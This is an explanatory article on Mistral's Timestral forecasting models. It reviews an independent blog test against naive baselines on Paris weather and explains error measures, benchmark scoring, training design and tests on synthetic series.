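# An independent test of Mistral's Timestral forecasting models against naive baselines on Paris weather

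## The experiment and the terms needed to read it

Timestral is a family of four forecasting models that the French AI company Mistral released on 15 October 2026. A Timestral model takes a series of past measurements, such as temperatures or sensor readings, and predicts how the series is likely to continue. According to Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026), the largest model ranks first on the field's three main public benchmarks. Five days after the release, the developer Sam Labbe, who writes on the programming site dev.to as slabb, published an independent test in *Mistral's Timestral is #1 by 0.003 MASE. I ran it* (2026).

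Labbe compared the models with forecasting rules that fit on one line of code, such as "repeat yesterday", which uses the previous day's values as the next day's forecast. The tests used an artificial series, produced by a rule known in advance, and fresh weather data from Paris. With one summer of past weather, the largest model forecast worse than "repeat yesterday". With three years, the same model beat every one-line rule by a third. A model that takes up 20 MB on disk matched one that takes up 837 MB. The results fit the closing words of the post's title, "the model was not the variable", since the outcome depended on how much history the model had and not on its size.

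The file sizes show which models these were. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and each one normally takes up four bytes. The largest Timestral has 209 million parameters, and Le Fil IA's *Mistral AI lance Timestral, une famille de modèles de prévision* (2026), a news item written by AI agents, gives its size as 837 MB. At four bytes per parameter, the 20 MB model is the smallest, with 5 million. Labbe refers to running "all three sizes", but Mistral released four, with 5, 28, 123 and 209 million parameters. The third model tested was therefore either the 28M or the 123M, and the other was not tested.

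All this comes from a single blog post, the 13th in a series that Labbe calls "receipts" and began on 5 October. Other instalments cover the internet's root key, stolen Telegram accounts and an attack on the Xbox. A second series, which Labbe began on 30 September with *The AI Act went live two months ago* (2026), is mostly about security, and four more of Labbe's posts carry the same date as the Timestral test. Labbe is therefore a prolific generalist rather than a forecasting specialist, but one who tends to run the software under discussion. The day before the Timestral post, in *I put a logging proxy in front of an LLM client* (2026), Labbe published a one-file program and the raw output it had captured. The account of the Timestral test given here is based on the post's title and summary, which omit the weather variable, the data source, how far ahead the forecasts reached, the error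 measure, the number of days tested and the rule used to generate the artificial series.

### Series, context and horizon

A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity in time order, such as the temperature at a weather station every hour or the sales of a shop every day. If y₁, y₂, …, yₜ are the values so far, a forecasting method is a function f that turns them into an estimate of the value h steps later:

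ŷₜ₊ₕ = f(y₁, …, yₜ)

That is the definition in *The Unreasonable Difficulty of Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a blog essay on why the task resists machine learning. The number h is the horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast reaches. With hourly data, a forecast of the next 24 hours has a horizon of 24 steps. Errors usually grow with the horizon, because the temperature can change more in a week than in an hour. An error figure is therefore hard to interpret without its horizon.

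The context is the stretch of past values that the user gives the model to forecast from. A weather service with a century of temperature records may give a model only the last ninety days. In Labbe's test, "one summer" and "three years" are lengths of context.

### Fitting one series or training on many

For decades, forecasters usually fitted a small statistical model to each series. The best known is ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average). It forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of the last few values and its own last few errors, often after replacing the values with the changes from one step to the next. The forecaster estimates the weights from a single series and has to estimate them again for a different one, because such models, as Mistral puts it, "learn only from that series' history". Neural networks such as PatchTST can learn from many related series, but users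 still typically train them from scratch on each new dataset.

The developer of a time-series foundation model trains it once on a very large and varied collection of series, then leaves its parameters fixed. The user supplies the recent history of a new series as context and gets a forecast without a fitting step. Forecasting a series that the model was neither trained nor tuned on is called zero-shot forecasting. In the conference tutorial *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data*, Zhang, Ansari and colleagues (2026) attribute this ability to temporal patterns that many series share and that a model can learn from a large and diverse collection. Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM are well-known time-series foundation models.

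In *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, shako (2026), a forecaster who has worked at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, describes time series foundation models as borrowing much of the architecture of language models and the practice of gathering huge training sets, with series in place of words. Developers add more and more artificial series to those sets. They hope the parameters will come to hold general facts about how data behave over time, so that a few weeks of an unfamiliar series are enough to forecast it. The post calls this "not a crazy hypothesis", though as a whole it argues against betting on ever larger models of this kind.

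Extra history affects a fitted model differently from one used zero-shot, which matters for interpreting Labbe's result. Fitting an ARIMA model to three years of data instead of three months changes its weights, and so in effect produces a different model. A foundation model used zero-shot stays the same when it is given three years of context instead of three months, so if it goes from losing to "repeat yesterday" to clearly beating it, the cause must be the input.

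### The rules a model has to beat

A naive baseline is a forecasting rule that needs no training. Four of them come up again and again, and they can disagree widely. Suppose that it is six in the morning on a June day, the thermometer reads 13 °C, and someone wants a forecast for three in the afternoon. With invented but plausible readings, the rules give these answers:

| Rule | What it gives as the forecast | Forecast for 3 p.m. |
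|---|---|---|
| Last value | The latest measurement, held for every future step | 13 °C |
| Repeat yesterday | The value at the same hour on the previous day | 24 °C |
| Seasonal naive, yearly cycle | The value at the same hour and date last year | 19 °C |
| Historical average | The average for that hour and date over past years | 22 °C |

"Seasonal naive" is the general name for any rule that repeats the value from one full cycle earlier. If a cycle has m steps, the forecast for the coming cycle is

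ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ

for h from 1 to m. With hourly data and m = 24 this is "repeat yesterday", and with m = 168 it repeats last week. With one measurement a day and m = 1 it becomes the last-value rule, so "repeat yesterday" is a slightly different opponent depending on how often the thermometer is read. Meteorologists call the historical average climatology.

Each rule has its own weakness. The last value is a poor guide to the afternoon when the forecast is made at dawn. "Repeat yesterday" handles the daily rise and fall but fails on the day a cold front arrives. Last year's value depends on the chance weather of a single day. An average over many years smooths that out but ignores this week's weather. "Repeat yesterday" needs only one day of records, while the yearly rule needs twelve months and the average needs several years.

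Forecasters insist on such comparisons because an error figure is hard to judge on its own. An average error of 1.5 °C would be very good during two weeks of storms but poor in a settled spell, when each day's temperature is within a degree of the day before. A naive rule's error on the same days shows how hard they were to forecast. The rule also takes almost no computation, so even an advanced model isn't worth running if it can't improve on the rule's forecasts. Svetunkov (2026), in *Another important Naïve method*, recommends seasonal naive as a benchmark whenever the data have a seasonal pattern.

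There is less agreement on which naive rule to use. Tim, a data scientist in Berlin who writes the blog *Minimize Regret*, complained in December 2025 that the technical report on Chronos-2 used seasonal naive for every dataset, and praised the researchers Uniejewski and Weron for using a naive rule that suited their problem. His complaint is reasonable, because a badly chosen baseline makes a model look better than it is. An office's electricity use on a Monday resembles the previous Monday's, not Sunday's, so beating "repeat yesterday" there would prove very little. The same rule is harder to beat for temperature, which tends to be similar from one day to the next.

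The comparison with naive baselines matters because foundation models are still in what shako calls a "knife fight" with statistical methods half a century old. *The Unreasonable Difficulty of Time Series Forecasting* tested about fifteen methods. The seasonal rules and the foundation models were both well ahead where the seasonal pattern was strong and stable, but on many other series the sophisticated models did little better than naive ones. Stein (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, found that prominent foundation models often fell short of near-perfect forecasts even on plain trends and repeating waves, where such forecasts should be trivial.

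### Measuring the miss

The mean absolute error, or MAE, is the simplest score for a forecast. It is the average size of the gap between the forecast and what happened at each step, whether the forecast was too high or too low. Misses of 1 °C, 2 °C and 1.5 °C give an MAE of 1.5 °C. MAE is in the units of the series, so it is easy to picture but can't be used to compare a temperature forecast with a sales forecast.

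The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, gets rid of the units. It divides the MAE of the forecast by the average miss of a naive rule over the history of the same series:

MASE = MAE of the forecast ÷ average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the history

If the naive rule's average error is 2.0 °C and the model's is 1.5 °C, the MASE is 1.5 ÷ 2.0 = 0.75. Lower is better, and 1 means the two average errors are equal.

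MASE depends on the naive rule used in the denominator, so two MASE figures are comparable only if they share a denominator. Temperature changes by perhaps 0.6 °C on average from one hour to the next and perhaps 2.0 °C from one day to the next. The same forecasts, with an MAE of 1.5 °C, would then have a MASE of 0.75 against "repeat yesterday" and 2.5 against "repeat the previous hour". Software makers also use different rules. Qlik's *Scoring time series models* (2026), the documentation of a commercial analytics product, uses a forecast that holds the last available value for all future steps.

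A MASE above 1 also does not always mean that the naive rule would have done better. The denominator is the rule's average error over the history, and the test days may be harder to predict. For example, if "repeat yesterday" missed by an average of 2.0 °C over the history but 2.6 °C during an unsettled test week, a model that missed by 2.2 °C that week would have a MASE of 1.1 even though it beat the rule. The safest way to find out whether a model beats "repeat yesterday" is to run both on the same days and compare their errors.

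Public benchmarks combine many series into one number. On GIFT-Eval, one of the benchmarks that Mistral used, the published MASE is relative to seasonal naive across 97 test configurations, according to The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026). Seasonal naive itself scores 1. The 0.003 in Labbe's title is the gap on this leaderboard between the largest Timestral, at 0.658, and a rival model, t0-gamma, at 0.661, according to Le Fil IA. On a series where seasonal naive misses by 2.0 °C, a difference of 0.003 is 0.006 °C. An error one third smaller than seasonal naive's would be about 1.3 °C, an improvement of nearly 0.7 °C.

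## Timestral and its scores on public benchmarks

Anyone can download the four Timestral models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the code that runs them from GitHub. Mistral's technical report, *Timestral*, by Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026), describes the models most fully and lists the scores of their main rivals on the day of release. All four models have the same architecture and training and differ only in size. The 5M model has eight layers, and the 209M model has 24 wider ones.

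### From a history to a range of forecasts

A Timestral model first cuts the history into patches of 32 consecutive values, which for hourly temperatures is just over a day. It turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch. A Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, then repeatedly updates each token with information from other tokens. A last step converts the results into a forecast for each hour.

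The input doesn't include dates or indicate whether the values are hourly or daily. Unless the user adds a calendar as an extra series, a Timestral model can infer that it is June in Paris only from the temperatures.

For each future hour, the model gives 21 quantiles, at levels from 1% to 99%. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of staying below, so if the 90% quantile for 3 p.m. is 27 °C, the temperature should have a 90% chance of being lower than that. The 50% quantile, or median, can serve as a single forecast, and the distance between the outer quantiles shows how uncertain that forecast is.

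Mistral trained the models to produce these quantiles with a penalty known as the pinball loss. If τ is the level of the quantile and e is the actual value minus the predicted one, the penalty is

max(τe, (τ − 1)e)

For the 90% quantile, τ is 0.9. A prediction that is 2 °C too low receives a penalty of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while one that is 2 °C too high receives a penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The total penalty is therefore smallest when only one outcome in ten exceeds the prediction, which is the definition of a 90% quantile.

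Timestral can also use covariates, which are series that inform a forecast but are not forecast themselves. Some are known only up to the present, such as readings from a second sensor. Others extend into the future, such as public holidays, planned factory shutdowns or a weather forecast from another source. The training data also includes future values of the target series, the one being forecast. To keep those values from reaching the forecast indirectly, the designers let covariates with known future values exchange information only with each other.

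### Training on artificial series

Mistral first trained the models only on artificial series, then for far fewer steps on a mixture of artificial and real ones. The artificial series had varied trends, seasonal cycles and noise, and some had sudden shifts in level or isolated events. The context was 8,192 values long in the first stage and 32,768 in the second, or about 3.7 years of hourly data.

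Petralia and colleagues explain in terms of probability why invented data can teach a model to forecast real series. Suppose that some unknown process f generated the series. A forecaster who does not know f should consider every process that could have produced the history, and average their forecasts according to how probable each process is:

p(future | history) = ∫ p(future | history, f) p(f | history) df

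Calculating this average for each new series would be slow, but a network trained on a huge number of generated series can approximate it in one step. The training data determine which processes the model initially treats as plausible. If too many of the training series are erratic, the model's ranges will be too wide for a regular series, and if too few are, its ranges will be too narrow.

### Decoupled Horizon Forecasting

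The architecture's main novelty is a way to train a model to forecast far ahead. A model that predicts only the next patch can forecast further by using its own predictions as input, but then its errors build up. The developers of several recent models, including Google's TimesFM-3 and Datadog's Toto 2.0, avoid this by hiding patches during training, so that the model has to forecast across a gap.

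In a training series with patches numbered 0 to 6, for example, the developers hide patch 2 to train the model to forecast patch 3 from two patches back. Patch 1 is then the latest data the model can see. Patch 2 stays hidden when the model forecasts patches 4, 5 and 6, although it would be available in real use. Training for longer forecasts in this way leaves more gaps in the histories the model learns from.

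Mistral calls its alternative Decoupled Horizon Forecasting, or DHF. It works as follows:

1. Each patch gets a context token, which holds its actual values. The calculation for this token uses only the data up to and including that patch.
2. Each patch to be forecast also gets a prediction token. This starts out as the same learned list of numbers at every position and holds none of the patch's values.
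3. The training program divides the series into forecast blocks of varying length, for example patches 2–3 and patches 4–6.
4. A prediction token draws on the context tokens from before its block, and on the prediction tokens in its block up to its own position.
5. The program compares the resulting forecasts with the actual values and adjusts the model's parameters.

With these blocks, the forecasts for patches 2 and 3 use the data up to patch 1, and the forecasts for patches 4 to 6 use the data up to patch 3. No information passes from prediction tokens to context tokens, so the model can process the history once and use it for every block. This approach roughly doubles the number of tokens during training.

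In use, Timestral forecasts a single block after the history and can produce 1,024 values in one pass, or nearly 43 days of hourly data. For longer horizons, it forecasts block by block and treats its own median forecasts as data. DHF also keeps gaps in the data separate from the values to be forecast. When a model is trained by hiding patches, a patch missing because of a broken sensor looks the same as one the model should predict, whereas Timestral flags each missing value individually.

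These are good reasons to expect better forecasts, but Petralia and colleagues do not compare DHF with masking in an otherwise identical model. The benchmark scores depend on both the architecture and the training data, so it is unclear how much DHF contributes to them.

### How the benchmarks keep score

GIFT-Eval is the oldest of the three benchmarks that Mistral used. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) combines 23 datasets with about 144,000 series from fields such as energy, sales, transport and nature. Some datasets appear at more than one frequency, and many have short, medium and long horizons, which makes 97 configurations. The last tenth of each dataset is the test period, which a model forecasts in consecutive, non-overlapping windows.

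For each configuration i, the benchmark divides the model's error by that of seasonal naive on the same test data:

rᵢ = MASE of the model ÷ MASE of seasonal naive

For a single series, the denominators inside the two MASE figures cancel. The ratio is then simply the model's average miss divided by seasonal naive's average miss over the same days, so a ratio above 1 always means that the model did worse. The overall score is the geometric mean of the ratios:

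score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₉₇)^(1/97)

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *It's TIME* that multiplying the error ratios, instead of adding them, lets half the baseline's error on one dataset cancel out twice its error on another. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, but their ordinary average is 1.25.

The score is an average, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between datasets. Error ratios of 0.5 and 0.9 on two datasets have a geometric mean of √0.45, or about 0.67, but someone whose data resemble the second dataset would get forecasts only a tenth better than those of a one-line rule. Ratios of 0.4 and 1.12 also give about 0.67, and with those the model does worse than the rule on the second dataset. A good benchmark score is therefore compatible with Labbe's one-summer result, in which the largest Timestral did worse than "repeat yesterday".

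Seasonal naive is also not always the best simple rule. On the sales data in Aksu and colleagues' 2024 results, a forecast that held the last value scored 0.935 on a measure of the whole forecast range, better than seasonal naive's 1. The choice of baseline affects how impressive a model's score looks but not its ranking, because the baseline's error appears in every model's score and cancels out when the benchmark compares two models.

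TIME uses the same scoring on 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. Qiao and colleagues chose these datasets partly to reduce the risk that models had been trained on the test data. They set the horizons of the 98 tasks to match what people in each field need to forecast. They also screened for series that were nearly constant or indistinguishable from random noise, so TIME contains fewer of them than a random sample of real-world data would.

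Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) built the third benchmark, *fev-bench*, from 100 tasks, 46 of them with covariates. Its skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the ratios, so a skill of 39% means an average error 39% below seasonal naive's. By their count, nature accounts for 16 of TIME's 50 datasets but only 5 of the 96 in fev-bench. A ranking on fev-bench therefore mostly reflects performance in areas like energy, cloud computing and retail, and is weak evidence of how well a model forecasts weather.

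Each benchmark's second measure scores the whole range of forecast quantiles. GIFT-Eval and TIME use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and fev-bench uses the scaled quantile loss (SQL), which is based on the pinball loss.

### The scores at release

The Forecasting Company's t0-gamma was the strongest model outside the Timestral family on all six measures. The percentages in the last column come from converting the skill scores back into errors so that all the rows are comparable.

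| Measure | Timestral-209M | t0-gamma | TimesFM-3 | Timestral's error relative to t0-gamma's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval, MASE | 0.6575 | 0.6608 | 0.6668 | 0.5% lower |
| GIFT-Eval, CRPS | 0.4460 | 0.4520 | 0.4557 | 1.3% lower |
| TIME, MASE | 0.6262 | 0.6370 | 0.6398 | 1.7% lower |
| TIME, CRPS | 0.5223 | 0.5340 | 0.5363 | 2.2% lower |
| fev-bench, MASE skill | 39.49% | 37.99% | 37.82% | 2.4% lower |
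| fev-bench, SQL skill | 50.39% | 49.42% | 48.99% | 1.9% lower |

Mistral's announcement mentions first place on five measures because it leaves out MASE skill on fev-bench. It also says the model beat the previous state of the art with two-thirds as many parameters. That ratio fits TimesFM-3, which has 331 million parameters, better than t0-gamma, which has 256 million.

Timestral's first place is among pre-trained models used zero-shot. Mistral counted 83 such entries on GIFT-Eval, but the full leaderboard also includes other systems, some of which combine several models. *IBM, 시계열 모델 4종의 분위수 예측을 하나로 합치는 Granite Timeseries Ensemble R1* (2026), a post of 28 October on the Korean PyTorch forum, gives the total as 153. A system's rank can depend heavily on which competitors are included. IBM described its new combination of four models as third among eligible systems, using its own eligibility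 rule about licences, but the system was 39th by MASE rank among all 153 entries. Mistral's restriction is easier to defend, since a user who wants one ready-made model has little use for a comparison with combinations of several.

The top of the table changes quickly. In mid-September, The Forecasting Company still ranked TimesFM-3 first among the zero-shot models it compared. A month later, t0-gamma and the two largest Timestral models had overtaken it on GIFT-Eval. Qiao and colleagues had already noted that progress on that benchmark was slowing. The leading models are now so close that a small improvement is enough to take the lead.

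### What a margin of 0.003 can mean

Labbe's figure is correct and amounts to a difference of 0.5%. But the post's summary says the models "top three benchmarks — by 0.003 MASE", and that margin applies to only one benchmark and one measure. It is the smallest of the six margins, and the others are about three to five times as large in percentage terms.

Mistral got all these results with a single checkpoint, meaning one fixed set of trained parameters, and without combining models. Those benchmarks don't obviously favor Mistral either, since Woo, Ansari and two of TIME's designers have all worked on rival forecasting models or for companies that make them. On a fourth benchmark, IND-Eval, which covers industrial data, the largest Timestral had about 7% less error than t0-gamma, although Mistral ran that comparison itself. Timestral's first place every time is better evidence of its accuracy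 than the size of any one lead.

Still, the six results are not independent, because the two measures on each benchmark use the same forecasts and fev-bench takes some of its datasets from GIFT-Eval. The 0.5% margin would also have disappeared if t0-gamma's error had been 38% lower on just one of the 97 configurations, or about 5% lower on ten of them.

Shchur and colleagues warn that small gains can vanish or reverse after minor changes to a benchmark. They propose drawing 1,000 random sets of tasks from the benchmark, allowing repeats within each set, and recalculating the difference between two models on each set. If the range containing the middle 95% of the results includes zero, the lead may be due to the choice of tasks. Petralia and colleagues instead report how often each model wins, and the largest Timestral beat every selected competitor on a majority of tasks. A bare majority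 would be weak evidence that one model is better. If two equally good models competed on 97 independent tasks, one or the other would win 55 or more about one time in five, and the GIFT-Eval configurations are not independent, because many share a dataset.

An average improvement of 0.5% might be real and even worth having for a company that forecasts thousands of very different series. But it is almost useless for predicting which model will do better on one particular series, because the differences between models vary much more than that from dataset to dataset. On TIME as a whole, Amazon's Chronos-2 has about 6% less error than Timer-S1, a lead more than ten times as large as Timestral's on GIFT-Eval. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) gives both models' scores on one of TIME's datasets, hourly solar power in Australia. Chronos-2 was ahead on one-day forecasts, with a MASE of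 0.569 against 0.586, but behind on one-week forecasts, at 0.618 against 0.578.

A forecast with a low error may still not be useful. Qiao and colleagues found that foundation models often predict a nearly flat line for series with large swings. Such a line can score well because it is never very far off, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know when the next peak will come. In one of their examples, TimesFM-2.5 had a respectable MASE of 0.662 but missed the spikes in the series.

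A highly ranked model can also do very badly on an easy series. *Foundation or Formula* (2026) compares TimesFM-3, whose GIFT-Eval error is within 1.5% of Timestral's, with classical methods on simulated data. In one test, the series had grown and then levelled off near 200. TimesFM-3 predicted a decline, and its average forecast had fallen to 128 by the 48th step, while the series stayed level. Its MASE over the 48 steps was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for seasonal naive.

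## The test on a synthetic series with a known rule

Labbe also tested the three Timestral models and the naive baselines on a synthetic series from a generator, a program that produces a series according to a fixed rule, usually with random noise added. The summary of Labbe's post doesn't include any scores for this test.

Testing on a synthetic series with a known rule shows how good a forecast can be. If a model misses the temperature in Paris by 1.5 °C on average, nobody knows whether 1.4 °C was achievable. With a synthetic series, the tester can calculate the irreducible error, which is the error left to a forecaster who knows the rule exactly but can't predict the noise. The tester can then compare the model's error with both this minimum and the higher error of a naive baseline.

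### The largest possible gain on a fixed cycle

A simple example, which is an illustration and not Labbe's generator, shows how close together those two points can be. Suppose the temperature follows the same cycle every day, plus noise:

yₜ = cₜ + eₜ

Here cₜ is the cycle's value for that hour. The program draws new noise eₜ for each hour from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

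A forecaster who knows the cycle predicts cₜ and misses by eₜ. Past values contain no information about the next eₜ, so no forecast can do better on average. The irreducible error is the average size of the normal noise, s√(2/π), or about 0.80s.

"Repeat yesterday" predicts cₜ + eₜ₋₂₄. It gets the cycle right but includes yesterday's noise, so its error is eₜ − eₜ₋₂₄. The two noise terms are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the error is s√2 and the MAE about 1.13s. Averaging the same hour over the last k days reduces the old noise and gives a standard deviation of s√(1 + 1/k).

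| Forecast | MAE | Excess over the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat yesterday | 1.13s | 41% |
| Average of the last 7 days | 0.85s | 7% |
| Average of the last 92 days | 0.80s | 0.5% |
| The cycle itself | 0.80s | none |

The largest possible gain over "repeat yesterday" is therefore 1 − 1/√2, or 29%, however large the noise. A model that beat "repeat yesterday" by 25% would have achieved 85% of the possible improvement, but would do only about as well as a seven-day average. A lead of a third, which Labbe reports for Paris, would be impossible on this series.

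One summer of data is also enough here for a plain average to come within 0.5% of the best possible forecast, so three years of history could hardly help. Models of very different sizes could tie simply because there was little room to improve on that average.

The 29% limit depends on the noise being normal. If every value within a fixed range is equally likely, the limit is 25%. For Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values than normal noise, it is 33%. The limit can't exceed 50% for any independent noise, because the difference between two noise values is never larger than the sum of their sizes. It approaches 50% when the noise consists of rare, large spikes, because "repeat yesterday" misses each spike when it happens and then wrongly predicts it again the next day.

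### Noise that lasts for days

A day that is warmer than usual is often followed by another, so temperatures don't scatter independently around a cycle. Let r be the correlation between deviations from the cycle on the latest day and on the day to be forecast. If r is 0.8 and today is 5 °C warmer than the cycle, the best forecast for the same hour tomorrow is 4 °C above the cycle.

In general, the best forecast adds r times the latest deviation to the cycle. The variance of its error is s²(1 − r²), while repeating the latest day gives a variance of 2s²(1 − r). Since 1 − r² equals (1 − r)(1 + r), the ratio of the two errors is

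best possible error ÷ error of repeating the latest day = √((1 + r)/2)

When r is 0, the ratio is 0.71, which gives the same 29% limit as before. As r approaches 1, the ratio also approaches 1, and the possible improvement over repeating the latest day shrinks to zero.

The correlation usually falls with distance. If it is 0.8 after one day and shrinks by the same factor each day, it is 0.8⁷, or 0.21, after a week. With deviations that have a standard deviation of 3 °C, the errors are as follows:

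| Days ahead | Correlation | MAE of repeating the latest day | Best possible MAE | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.51 °C | 1.44 °C | 5% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 2.36 °C | 2.06 °C | 13% |
| 7 | 0.21 | 3.01 °C | 2.34 °C | 22% |
| 14 | 0.04 | 3.31 °C | 2.39 °C | 28% |

One day ahead, even the best possible forecast would reduce the naive rule's error by only 0.08 °C. An error 5% below the naive rule's would be the best possible result one day ahead but a poor one a week ahead. After the first week, the lowest possible error hardly grows, so the possible improvement increases mostly because the naive rule gets worse.

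The formula assumes that the latest day contains everything useful about the future. If older values contain more, the possible gain is larger.

### Trained networks against the best possible forecast

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *SynTSBench*. They generated series whose best possible forecast they could calculate, then trained 15 neural networks on the earlier part of each series. In one set of tests, the networks received 96 past values and forecast the next ten.

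Two of the series, white noise and a random walk, have opposite best forecasts. White noise has no cycle and its values are independent of each other, so the best forecast is the long-run mean, whatever the latest value is. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus new noise, so the best forecast is the latest value.

| Series | Best possible MAE | Closest network | Furthest network |
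|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.791 | TSMixer, 0.792 | N-HiTS, 1.038 |
| Random walk | 1.777 | SegRNN, 1.798 | TSMixer, 4.753 |

TSMixer was almost perfect on white noise but the worst of all on the random walk. No method could have beaten the last-value rule on the random walk, and SegRNN came within about 1% of it. In an ordinary comparison with a baseline, SegRNN's loss to the rule would look like a failure.

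In another series from the same set, each value depended on the one 50 steps earlier, and the last value was nearly useless for forecasting. Repeating the last value gave an MAE of 1.587. By using older values, an ARIMA model achieved 0.802, 49% lower.

For forecasts 96 steps ahead on a simulated temperature sensor, the lowest possible MAE was 0.177. The best network, PaiFilter, reached 0.197, about 12% higher, and the worst network's MAE was almost twice the minimum.

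The white-noise result also shows why the length of a test matters. The figures fit normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, for which the theoretical minimum MAE is 0.798, but the best forecast scored 0.791 because the test values varied slightly less than average. In a test on one week of hourly values, chance would typically move a perfect forecaster's MAE by about 6%. A fair comparison therefore scores the model against forecasts made with the known rule for the same hours. If a model still scores clearly below the irreducible error over a long test, the code probably contains a mistake, such as letting future values leak into the history.

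A tester who generates the series can also score forecasts against the clean signal, without the noise. Tan and colleagues did this using a signal mixed with noise of ten times its variance. Two neural networks, TimesNet and PatchTST, had mean squared errors of 1.033 and 1.086 against the noisy values, a difference of only 5%. Against the clean signal, their errors were 0.025 and 0.082, so PatchTST's was more than three times as large.

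### Zero-shot models on known rules

All these networks had trained on the series they were forecasting. Timestral works zero-shot, so *Foundations without Fundamentals* is a closer parallel. In that paper, Ghoroghchian and colleagues test Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on series from 28 generators, from straight lines to random walks. The models have to infer the type of series from its history alone.

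On independent normal noise, Chronos-2's MAE equalled that of the mean forecast and was 29% lower than that of repeating the last value, which is the largest gain possible in theory. On a random walk, its error was 2% higher than that of repeating the last value. Chronos-2 was therefore close to the best possible forecast on both series, although the best forecast ignores the latest value for the noise and repeats it for the random walk. It did much worse on exponential growth, a series without noise that a simple formula predicts exactly.

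The irreducible error also depends on what information the forecaster has. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave the models a second series that copied the target but ran ahead of it, revealing its future values. This makes even a random walk predictable, yet Chronos-2's error on the random walk fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of the last-value rule. A tester who didn't know the irreducible error might have taken this for a small success.

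*Investigating Simple Target-Covariate Relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues, 2026) used an even simpler rule. The target was the sum of two artificial series. Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, which is adapted from a model for data tables, received both series as covariates, including their future values. A model that identified the rule would make no error.

The test used random walks, forecast 24 steps ahead. With 12 past values, Chronos-2 had a normalized squared error of 7.945 and TabPFN-TS had one of 3.369. With 168 past values, their errors were 0.015 and 0.008. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which divides each error by the spread of the past values, because a longer stretch of a random walk usually has a larger spread. But that would cut the error of a constant forecast only about threefold, and Chronos-2's error fell more than 500-fold.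 The rule was the same throughout, but 12 values were too few for either model to apply it well.

### Familiar generators and changing rules

A good score on a generated series can be misleading if the model has trained on similar ones. Timestral's pre-training relied heavily on artificial series with trends, cycles and noise, so it very likely included series similar to a daily cycle with noise.

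*Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) describes the synthetic series used to train an earlier model, ForecastPFN. Each series combines a trend, seasonal cycles and noise, and the model is trained to predict the series without the noise. The cycle example above poses the same task of recovering the pattern and ignoring the noise.

In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of training generators can matter a great deal. They trained two small models on artificial series and tested them on real ones from the M4 forecasting competition. The models did badly on hourly data, however much history they were given. The training series contained no daily cycles, and adding them cut the zero-shot error by 43 to 63%. The effect could be smaller on a much larger model with more varied training data.

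A model doesn't necessarily do better on the kind of series it was pre-trained on, though. Berthelier and colleagues repeated their sum test with series from KernelSynth, a generator that Chronos-2's developers had used for pre-training. When the models forecast 24 values from 168 past values, TabPFN-TS had 47% less error than Chronos-2 on random walks and 93% less on the KernelSynth series. When they forecast 336 values from 672, Chronos-2 had less error on both, by a much larger margin on KernelSynth.

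Because of this overlap, a poor score on a simple cycle would show more about Timestral than a good one. A good score would confirm that the software and scoring work, and that the model can handle a pattern close to its training data. It would be weak evidence of how well the model forecasts a real series, which may follow a rule that no generator included.

The rule behind a real series can also change. In the cycle example, averaging over more days always improves the forecast, because the cycle never changes. Suppose instead that the average temperature rose by 2s three days ago and stayed there. "Repeat yesterday" would still have an MAE of 1.13s, since yesterday was already at the new level. The seven-day average would include four days at the old level, so its MAE would rise from 0.85s to about 1.30s, making it less accurate than "repeat yesterday".

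A tester can add such changes to a generator. Sprangers and colleagues' software can insert a sudden shift without changing the rest of the series, so a tester can measure the effect of the shift alone. With weather records, nobody can separate the rule from the noise in this way, and the irreducible error is unknown.

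## The test on Paris weather

Labbe also ran the Timestral models on Paris weather and compared them only with naive baselines. The models received one summer of past weather in one comparison and three years in another. If the data were hourly, those histories would contain about 2,200 and 26,300 values, and the longer one would fit within Timestral's longest training context.

The 209M model lost to "repeat yesterday" with one summer of data, but with three years it "beat everything by a third", and the 5M model matched it. In the post's summary, Labbe doesn't name the other rules or say how large the loss was. "By a third" most naturally means that the model's average error was a third smaller than the best rule's. If Labbe meant that the best rule's error was a third larger than the model's, then the model's error was 25% smaller.

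If both results come from the same test days, extending the history from one summer to three years cut the model's error by more than a third. The "repeat yesterday" rule uses only the last day of the history, so its error on those days is the same with either history. The model's error was above the rule's with the short history and about two-thirds of the rule's or less with the long one. If the test days differed, part of the improvement could reflect weather that was easier for the model to forecast.

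### Leaked benchmarks and fresh weather

Labbe used new weather data, which avoids a weakness of public benchmarks. Developers collect training data from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks, so a model may have trained on the values it is supposed to forecast. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this leakage. It is direct if the benchmark series itself was in the training data, and indirect if a closely related series was, such as a nearby sensor's record of the same storms.

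Leakage is common enough that developers mention it when they report rankings. According to its model card, *TimeTron v2 33M*, a small forecasting model, was trained on data that include series from GIFT-Eval's test datasets. IBM Research says its FlowState-r1.1 leads that benchmark among models that are "without data leakage" and meet other conditions.

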